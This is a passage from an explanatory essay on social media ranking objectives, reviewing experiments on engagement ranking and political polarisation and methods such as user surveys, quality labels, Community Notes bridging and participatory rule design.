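The most direct test of engagement as a proxy for value to the user is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

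The table gives the differences in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.1 means that a random tweet from the list with the higher average outscores one from the other list about 53% of the time. A difference of 0.5 raises that to about 64%.

| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
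| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent in the tweet | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. In these ratings, participants liked the tweets it selected only slightly better overall, and they liked the political ones less. This fits the idea that people act on impulses they don't endorse, but it doesn't prove it, since some participants may have been giving the respectable answer when they said they didn't want angry political tweets.

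A third list contained the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. It had less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Because half of the twenty or so tweets had been picked for engagement, the list may have had few civil tweets from opponents to draw on. A platform could choose from far more tweets and might get a better result.

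The study compared tweets at a single moment and didn't change anyone's feed, so it can't show lasting effects. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Engagement differs from approval partly because people also react to disagreement. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) tested Facebook advertisements with no comments, a supportive comment, an opposing comment or one of each. Comments of any kind made users more likely to expand the post, by about 0.05 percentage points on a base of 0.25%. Advertisements with opposing comments then drew more interactions and link clicks than those with supportive ones. A formula that rewards interactions would favour the disputed advertisement, although the experiment varied only the comments and did not change Facebook's ranking.

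### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

Meta's 2020 test of newest-first feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. It ran during the American election, so academics could also use it to measure political effects. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. People with the newest-first feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

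None of this detectably changed their political attitudes, including *affective polarisation*, the dislike of people who support the other party. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Related experiments on Meta's platforms removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and they also found no effect on polarisation.

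These results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking was dividing Americans during those months. They are weaker evidence about its earlier effects, because everyone in the experiment had already used a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

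Among the 1,206, those who moved to the ranked feed became more engaged by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current news became more conservative by 0.12. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of the political measures. This group was three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the lack of change. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

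The asymmetry may come from the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants let the researchers save the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The ranked feeds also contained more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and those follows remain when the ranking is turned off. By the end, even their chronological feeds held about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

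Gauthier and colleagues accept that the two groups may differ in other ways. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same, but it can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as a wish for control. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment also doesn't establish why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Earlier research found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, when the company had different owners.

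This is the best field evidence that a feed can change its users. A change of opinion isn't bad in itself, but an engagement objective doesn't measure it, so the company would record only that someone used X more.

### Is a chronological feed neutral, or better liked?

Recommendations influence whom people follow, as they did on X, so a chronological feed can still show the effects of a ranking long after someone has switched the ranking off. The experiments therefore don't support treating newest-first as a feed without interference, as critics of engagement ranking sometimes do.

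A newest-first feed also favours people who post a lot. If a user follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, half of her feed comes from that one account. An expert commenting on the Meta studies in Tech Policy Press's *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* made a similar point. The expert also argued that the chronological feed was not a reasonable alternative, because people liked its content less, saw more untrustworthy material and left sooner.

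That judgement may be too harsh, because users chose their friends, pages and groups assuming that a ranking would hide most of the posts. Someone who had always had a chronological feed would probably follow fewer accounts and might like the result better. About a quarter of the participants in the X study were already using the chronological feed when it began, although X made the ranked feed the default. But the users Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the chronological feed only for political tweets.

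### Moving particular posts up or down

Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead kept X's ranking and moved only hostile political posts. A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

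In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of the treatment groups for seven days. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each interval comes close to zero, but two separate experiments produced opposite effects of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered reported anger while scrolling by about 5 points out of 100. There was no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

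The effect on engagement with X is less clear. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change. According to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describe the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog also reports that they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. In the preprint, they liked a smaller share than the control group (4.15% against 4.96%), but the difference wasn't significant. One week of data from about 700 people is probably too little to settle the question.

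The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more changes for longer. Its organisers invited researchers to submit ranking methods that might improve relations between groups, then chose three submissions and added two methods of their own. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 Americans who used either one of these five methods or the ordinary ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension again changed the feeds.

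| Method | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
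| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the thermometer scale. Stray and colleagues describe this as undoing two and a half years of American polarisation, which has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year on average. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that the feeds caused that rise.

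The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and three were significant. With that many outcomes, chance alone can easily make one look significant, so the finding calls for some caution. All five methods moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they share a control group, so they aren't five independent confirmations. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

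The effects on time spent are more surprising. People used Facebook for 0.37 minutes less a day and Reddit for 0.2 minutes less, but they used X for 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) more. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, changing the ranking should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform faces a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. That is a fair conclusion for X, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

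Across the five methods, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than under the ordinary ranking, a difference of 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which brought in posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Add News did, however, reduce hostility between parties. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly, even for the group that saw more news.

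### Effects beyond the feed

Recommenders can also change outcomes that have little to do with opinions. The professional network LinkedIn suggests people a user may know. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments that varied these suggestions for more than 20 million users over five years. Some versions suggested close contacts more often, and others distant acquaintances. During the experiments, users formed about 2 billion new connections and took about 600,000 new jobs.

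Moderately weak ties, measured by the number of contacts two people shared, led to the most job moves. Closer ties led to fewer, as did ties between people with almost no contacts in common. Strong ties led to more job moves in less digital industries.

A company can judge a suggestion tool by how many suggestions users accept. Two versions might do equally well on that measure while one helps more people change jobs, and the company would notice the difference only if it also measured job changes. In these experiments, the effect outside the target benefited many users, but the experiments can't show how many of the jobs they got would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

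In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested a different assumption, that people who keep using a service must be better off because it exists. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much leaving a platform was worth to them in money. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave for that time. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

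A student can hold both views, because being the only one to leave means missing what everyone else is talking about. She would appear satisfied in retention data, and in a survey that asked only how much she would want to be paid to give up her own account. The amount students gave for quitting on their own is more reliable than the amount they gave for everyone quitting, because they knew roughly what a month without an app is like but had never seen a whole campus leave one. The study is also about whether the platforms exist at all, so it can't show whether a different ranking would remove the problem.

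### Why the results differ

Five of these studies asked how people felt about the other party, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Study | Platform and date | Participants | What changed | Length | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Over 20,000 on each | Ranking turned off | 3 months | No detectable effect |
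| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | 806 | Nothing; people rated tweets from two lists | Single surveys | Worse after ranked tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | 4,965 | Ranking turned on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | 1,256 | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

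The two studies that found no effect compared a complete ranking with a chronological feed. Switching between them changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they expected to matter, and they recruited people whose feeds contained at least some politics.

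Results also depend on when reactions are measured. Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction right after each tweet, but a reader's annoyance with the other side may be forgotten by the evening. Views on a current event also seem to change more easily than party loyalties. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only polarisation, they would have concluded that X's feed had no political effect.

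The findings on polarisation also differ less than "effect" and "no effect" suggest. In the Meta experiments on chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources, the estimated effects were all below 0.03 standard deviations, and the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was 0.027. Whether effects this small are statistically significant depends largely on the sample and the statistical method.

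Like a company's A/B tests, all five studies involved only a small fraction of a platform's users, so they don't measure how creators would respond to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect their methods to work better if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, and some research supports the first reason, but their experiment couldn't test either.

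A model can roughly estimate the effect of changing every user's feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that giving everyone a chronological feed would reduce engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement would rise in about a third of the months it covers. Users would also spread their attention more evenly across the prominent accounts they already retweeted. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people respond to what they see.

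The results for X also predate its current system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that X released in 2025 and found that the company had by then built its language model, Grok, into moderation, post labelling and ranking. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are still good evidence that a ranking can change whom people follow and how they feel about their opponents, but the size and political direction of those effects may differ in the current feed.

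## Methods for specifying a better objective

In most of the experiments that improved a feed, researchers decided beforehand which posts should move up or down. A company that wants to rank posts by their value to the user also needs a source of judgements about that value, and then has to score every post, including the great majority that nobody has judged. The methods differ mainly in who supplies the judgements.

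### Surveys that train a ranking model

The most obvious method is to ask users. Companies usually ask about one post or video at a time, because answers about a whole service change little when the ranking changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It notes that Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was a very large change but raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

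Platforms get few survey answers about individual items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers. As at YouTube, engineers use these answers to train a model that predicts the missing ones.

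Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model trained on survey answers about short videos. The survey asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and engineers reduce the answers to yes or no. The model's inputs include predictions from the main ranking model. When Meta's older rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model, they agree 63.2% of the time, so more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong. In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta published these figures on its engineering blog without giving margins of error or the length of the test.

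Differences between people who do and don't answer surveys can distort the results. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of viewers but give 60% of the answers, and 80% of heavy users and 40% of light users are satisfied. The raw answers show 64% satisfied, but weighting each group by its true share of viewers lowers the figure to 48%. Weighting corrects only for traits the company has on record. *USM* (2024) presents a survey model designed to remove such bias, and states that after the model's launch on one platform, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

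The timing of the question matters too. Kuaishou asks only viewers who have watched at least seven seconds or half the video, so people who skip a video at once can't explain why. Li and colleagues found that viewers who reported being satisfied also engaged more with the video. This is only mildly reassuring, because they introduced the questionnaire on the grounds that behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, and close agreement between the two would make it unnecessary. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction labels, but it includes watch time and time in the app among its measures of user satisfaction, which brings back the assumption that behaviour shows how satisfied people are.

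### Retentive Relevance

In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether ranking by survey answers brought people back, although several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who all work at Meta, have since published some evidence in *Retentive Relevance*, from a video feed on a large social media platform.

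In their survey, viewers rate how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. The survey appears at random, even after videos the viewer skipped. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They also collected separate samples for two older questions: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and whether it matched the viewer's interests.

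They then tested which answers help predict whether someone comes back the next day. A model that used 28 days of past activity and other data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%, while adding the answer to either older question made no significant difference.

To use the answers in ranking, engineers trained a logistic regression to estimate p, the probability that a viewer would give one of the two favourable answers and not one of the two unfavourable ones. They left neutral answers out of the training data. The system then adjusts the ordinary score S:

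- if p is above 0.76, the new score is S + α;
- if p is below 0.38, the new score is S − β(0.38 − p);
- otherwise the score stays the same.

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.05, and one with p = 0.2 loses 0.09. The engineers set the upper threshold so that viewers would have answered favourably about roughly 80% of the boosted videos. For the lower threshold, they accepted 60% correct demotions, so viewers would have answered favourably about roughly 40% of the demoted videos.

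The A/B test ran for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |

Bakhshi and colleagues describe these figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions per user. The gain in retention is tiny, about one extra session in 3,300, and the range of error around it almost includes zero. The fall in complaints is larger and much more certain. The researchers list only the significant results and accept that two weeks is too short to establish any longer-run value to users.

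I would be more cautious about the question itself. It asks people whether they will come back, so it is not very surprising that their answers predict whether they do. A viewer may expect to return to videos he regrets watching. The older question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time is closer to measuring value, but it did not improve the forecast of next-day return. Being worth someone's time and bringing them back the next day may be largely different things, in which case a company has to choose between them. Meta reports that its Reels model, trained on the question about interests, did improve retention, so answers can improve a ranking without helping to forecast one person's return.

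All these models also predict individual answers rather poorly. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Viewers often respond quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

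### Quality labels

A *quality label* is a score for an item that is the same for every viewer, such as how informative or how toxic the item is. The score may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". The label then gets a weight in the ranking formula, like any predicted reaction.

The workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality label increase long-term retention. The best public evidence is the two experiments at Facebook and YouTube in which the effect on use reversed after the first weeks. Participants also reported that quality often falls as predicted engagement rises, especially for posts about politics or health. Facebook staff found in 2019 that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on the company's own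 system. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares.

Researchers can't establish how engagement relates to quality by looking only at what a feed displays. If a feed shows a post only when its engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10, a displayed post with an engagement score of 3 must have a quality score of at least 7, while one with an engagement score of 9 needs a quality score of only 1. Among displayed posts, quality will seem to fall as engagement rises, even if the two are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues give this kind of warning, and it weakens some of the evidence they collect, such as the finding that 60% to 80% of Facebook's most-viewed posts and links failed basic quality checks.

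They also expected language models to make labels cheaper. Later in 2024, *Analyzing User Preferences and Quality Improvement on Bing's WebPage Recommendation Experience* described a system that had learned only from clicks and was prone to serving clickbait. Microsoft's engineers improved it with quality labels generated by a language model. Bing's index for this service holds over 200 billion pages. A model can label far more of them than paid raters can, but it also repeats any mistake across all the pages it labels.

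A quality label that ignores the viewer will misjudge some items for some people. For example, an excellent beginner's guide to bread is useless to a baker. The labels also depend on who writes the guidelines, because raters who follow them faithfully will reproduce that person's idea of quality.

Users suggest that a post is of poor quality when they hide or dismiss it, but they rarely do. A 2022 analysis at Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When staff trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, and used the model in ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

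### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Platforms can use negative feedback to lower the posts that attract it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) uses it to work out how much every other reaction reveals about value. The paper treats value as a *latent variable*, one that nobody observes directly, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if she doesn't. The objective is the probability that the user values an item, given everything she did with it.

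The method needs an *anchor*, an action whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button on notifications and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. Likes would have been a worse anchor, because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. The designer must also diagram how the actions depend on each other. For example, a user can't reply to a tweet before opening it.

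A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Twitter's algorithm sends 1,000 notifications, and the designer assumes that users value half of them. Users click on 250 of the 1,000. Twitter also sends some notifications at random, which the designer assumes are worthless, and users click on 20% of those. If users click on the algorithm's 500 unvalued notifications at the same rate, those account for about 100 clicks. The other 150 clicks are on valued notifications, so a clicked notification has about a 60% chance of being one the user values.

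Now suppose that users press "See less often" on 20 of the 250 notifications they clicked. By assumption, all 20 are among the 100 they didn't value, so users press the button on 20% of the notifications they clicked but didn't value. If they press it on only 1% of the tweets they retweeted, then they didn't value about 5% of those tweets (1% / 20%), and a retweeted tweet has about a 95% chance of being valued. This last step assumes that, given whether a user clicked on a tweet and whether they value it, retweeting it doesn't affect how likely they are to press the button.

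Milli and colleagues fitted their full model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users.

| Action | Probability of value, full model | Without the link from clicking to "See less often" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.652 | 0.316 |
| Watching the video | 0.772 | 0.254 |
| Following a link | 0.836 | 0.320 |
| Replying | 0.932 | 0.570 |

The researchers' earlier version, in the right-hand column, gave most actions a figure below the assumed starting point of 0.5, which made them evidence that users did not value the tweet. The researchers then realised that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, and adding that link to the diagram made the figures plausible. The model also learned distinctions that a weighted sum can't express. For example, a long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought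 the user there (0.906), but not if the user was already in the app (0.641).

To judge whether the model measures value, the researchers used a handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence for construct validity.

| Evidence | Question for a feed |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the recorded actions cover what value means? |
| Thought processes | Do people press the buttons for the reasons the designer assumes? |
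| Internal structure | Do stronger actions come out as stronger evidence? |
| Other variables | Does the measure predict answers to surveys? |
| Consequences | Do fewer people complain or leave once the feed uses it? |

Milli and colleagues tested only the model's internal structure. That test is weaker than it looks, because they had used implausible results to correct the diagram and then treated plausible ones as evidence for it. The figure for replies would be worth checking against a survey. The researchers note that people reply in anger, yet the model puts a reply at 93%, presumably because people who reply rarely press "See less often".

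The comparison with random notifications can also mislead. Suppose the algorithm in the example had learned to choose tweets with teasing first lines, and clicks rose from 250 to 400. The same calculation would attribute 300 of the 400 clicks to value, so the estimated chance that a click indicates value would rise to 75%, even though clickbait had caused the increase. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained to attract clicks can distort the estimate in this way.

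### Bridging between people who disagree

*Bridging* favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

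Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The term f_u is the user's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

Nobody tells the program who is on which side. It finds all these numbers at once by minimising

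Σ(r − r̂)² + λ_i(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²),

which is the squared prediction error plus a penalty for large values.

In this example, each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and all are equally lenient (i_u = 0). A "helpful" rating counts as 1, any other rating counts as 0, and μ is 0.3. Ignoring the penalties, if a fraction a of one side and a fraction b of the other approve, the best fit has i_n = (a + b)/2 − μ.

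| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 90, all approve | 50, of whom 40 approve |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 10, none approve | 50, of whom 40 approve |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Note A would win a simple vote. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X displays notes with an i_n of at least 0.4, so it would display B and withhold A. A note with an i_n below −0.05 counts as "Not Helpful", which can lead to negative feedback for its author and for the people who rated it helpful.

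The penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. Suppose 100 raters with viewpoint +1 all approve. Fitting their ratings then requires i_n + f_n = 0.7, but the ratings don't determine how to divide the 0.7. If the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, the division with the smallest total penalty gives i_n only a sixth, or 0.12. Most of the approval is therefore attributed to shared viewpoint until somebody from the other side also approves.

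Some evidence suggests that this selects better material. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research by Twitter staff, which found that notes chosen this way scored higher on helpfulness and on correcting false information. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those with a politically uniform one. Results in feeds are more modest. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, neither of the two methods that used only bridging had a significant effect on polarisation by itself. Some smaller services have adopted the idea. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes one of them, Sparkable, a non-profit network that gives more visibility to posts rated highly by people who have disagreed on other topics.

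A group could exploit the rule by posing as the other side, using accounts that had first built up a record of rating like opponents. If four of note A's ten opponents were such accounts and approved of the note, i_n would rise to 0.4 and X would display it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X has added defences, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate together.

The formula represents viewpoint as a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its data, and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, the program can misclassify agreement between raters. For example, left-wing and right-wing raters from one country may take the same position on a border dispute, while everyone across the border objects to it. If the main division in the data is between left and right, the program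 can count the raters' agreement as agreement across opposing viewpoints.

Requiring agreement also hides correct notes that one side refuses to accept. That may be acceptable if it produces a label that both sides trust, but a whole feed ranked by the same rule would rarely show a minority's complaint that most people would rather not hear.

### Values written in words

A company can also state what it wants in a sentence and have a language model score posts against it. Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They took a measure of antidemocratic attitudes that social scientists had tested in surveys and turned its parts into instructions for a language model. The model rated each post on every part, and the total was used to rank posts. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings. In the experiments,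 American partisans whose feeds ranked high-scoring posts lower felt less hostile to the other party. Piccardi and colleagues later used the same idea to re-rank people's own feeds on X.

Starting from a tested measure has an advantage over asking a model whether a post is "good for democracy", because researchers have already debated the definition in public and anyone can read it. The company can also change the objective by rewriting a sentence, without hiring raters to relabel thousands of posts. But a measure that works for survey answers may work less well for posts. For example, someone who quotes a threat to condemn it uses the same words as someone who means it, and the model has to distinguish the two.

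Someone still has to choose the values. A later project, *Alexandria* (2025), lets users re-rank their own feeds by combining values from a library of dozens. Commercial tools give users similar control. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Graze Social and SkyFeed, which let people build feeds for the social network Bluesky, and Surf, which mixes sources from several networks. Graze also has a public marketplace where people can find feeds that others have designed.

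On most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any such control beyond choosing whom to follow, though one company raised participation by as much as ten times by making its controls easier to find. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the default can change the result this much, neither figure is a good estimate of what people want. A library of values therefore leaves most of the power with whoever sets the default.

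### Letting the people affected build the rule

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a non-profit that matches donated food with organisations that distribute it. Sending every donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but it can neglect poorer districts. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff to design the matching rule.

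Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as distance and poverty, and chose who should get the donation. A program learned a model of each person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their rule themselves, and then decide which version represented them better. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by a vote. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident in their models, and that the process improved how the algorithm distributed donations. It also exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's earlier decisions.

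Pairwise choices could be applied to dispatch quite easily. In the earlier example of two drivers and two jobs, managers had to decide how many extra minutes of pickup time, k, to accept for each extra pound that goes to the lower earner. A courier could set k without seeing the formula. If she accepts three extra minutes of pickup time to move £12 to the lower earner, her k is above 3/12 = 0.25. If she refuses nine extra minutes for the same £12, it is below 0.75. A few more comparisons would narrow the range.

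The vote is harder. *WeBuildAI* used a Borda count. With three options, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. Suppose eight customers and two couriers vote on who should get an order.

| Option | Each customer's points | Each courier's points | Total, one person one vote | Average, both groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest courier | 2 | 0 | 16 | 1.0 |
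| The courier who has waited longest | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| The courier who has earned least | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The order goes to the nearest courier if everyone's vote counts the same, but to the courier who has waited longest if customers and couriers have equal weight as groups. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the comparisons can't show which way of counting is right.

A dispatch program also chooses many pairs at once, so engineers would have to turn the votes into scores that a matching program can add up. That is probably manageable, but the conflict of interests is more serious. Donors and volunteers at a charity share a purpose, whereas saving a customer a minute may reduce a courier's pay. A courier who always works near the station could answer every comparison in favour of couriers near stations. Researchers could leave locations out of the comparisons, but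 she would still know whether she tends to be the one who waits. The couriers would also vote only on the matching rule. The company would still decide how many couriers to recruit and what each job pays, which may affect their earnings more.

### Whose answer counts, and who may change it

A company can consult people and still decide the result. Cunningham and colleagues observe that staff can try different survey wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. This can be reasonable, since a new measure ought to agree with sound older ones. But if staff keep rewording a question until users confirm what the company already believed, the survey provides very little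 information, even though it lends legitimacy to the company's decision.

Some of the people affected, such as a neighbour without an account whose parking draws forty comments, are never asked any questions. A platform could include them only by seeking them out, as *WeBuildAI* did with the organisations that received food.

Even a well-chosen term in the ranking formula may lose its influence through the company's A/B tests. Suppose a feed gives predicted survey answers a large weight, but the company launches a new version only if it raises the number of daily users. Each time a smaller weight raises that number in a test, the company adopts it, and after a few rounds the predicted answers may have little effect on the ranking.

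Couriers who had voted for a k of 0.5 would be in the same position if a manager could set it to 0.1 the following week. They could ask for a rule that any change needs a new vote. The company could reasonably reply that it must act at once when a storm halves the number of couriers on the road. The two sides would then have to agree on what counts as a storm.

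## Documenting and auditing an objective

Couriers who voted for a dispatch rule need a way to tell whether the company still follows it. The company needs a record too, because the people who chose a weight may have left by the time it causes problems.

### Reward Reports

Many AI developers already document their work. A *model card* describes a trained model, including its recommended uses, main performance figures and known ethical problems, and a *datasheet* describes a dataset. A model card for a courier app's refusal model could show that it predicts refusals equally well for new and experienced couriers, but leave out the number by which the dispatch formula multiplies each prediction.

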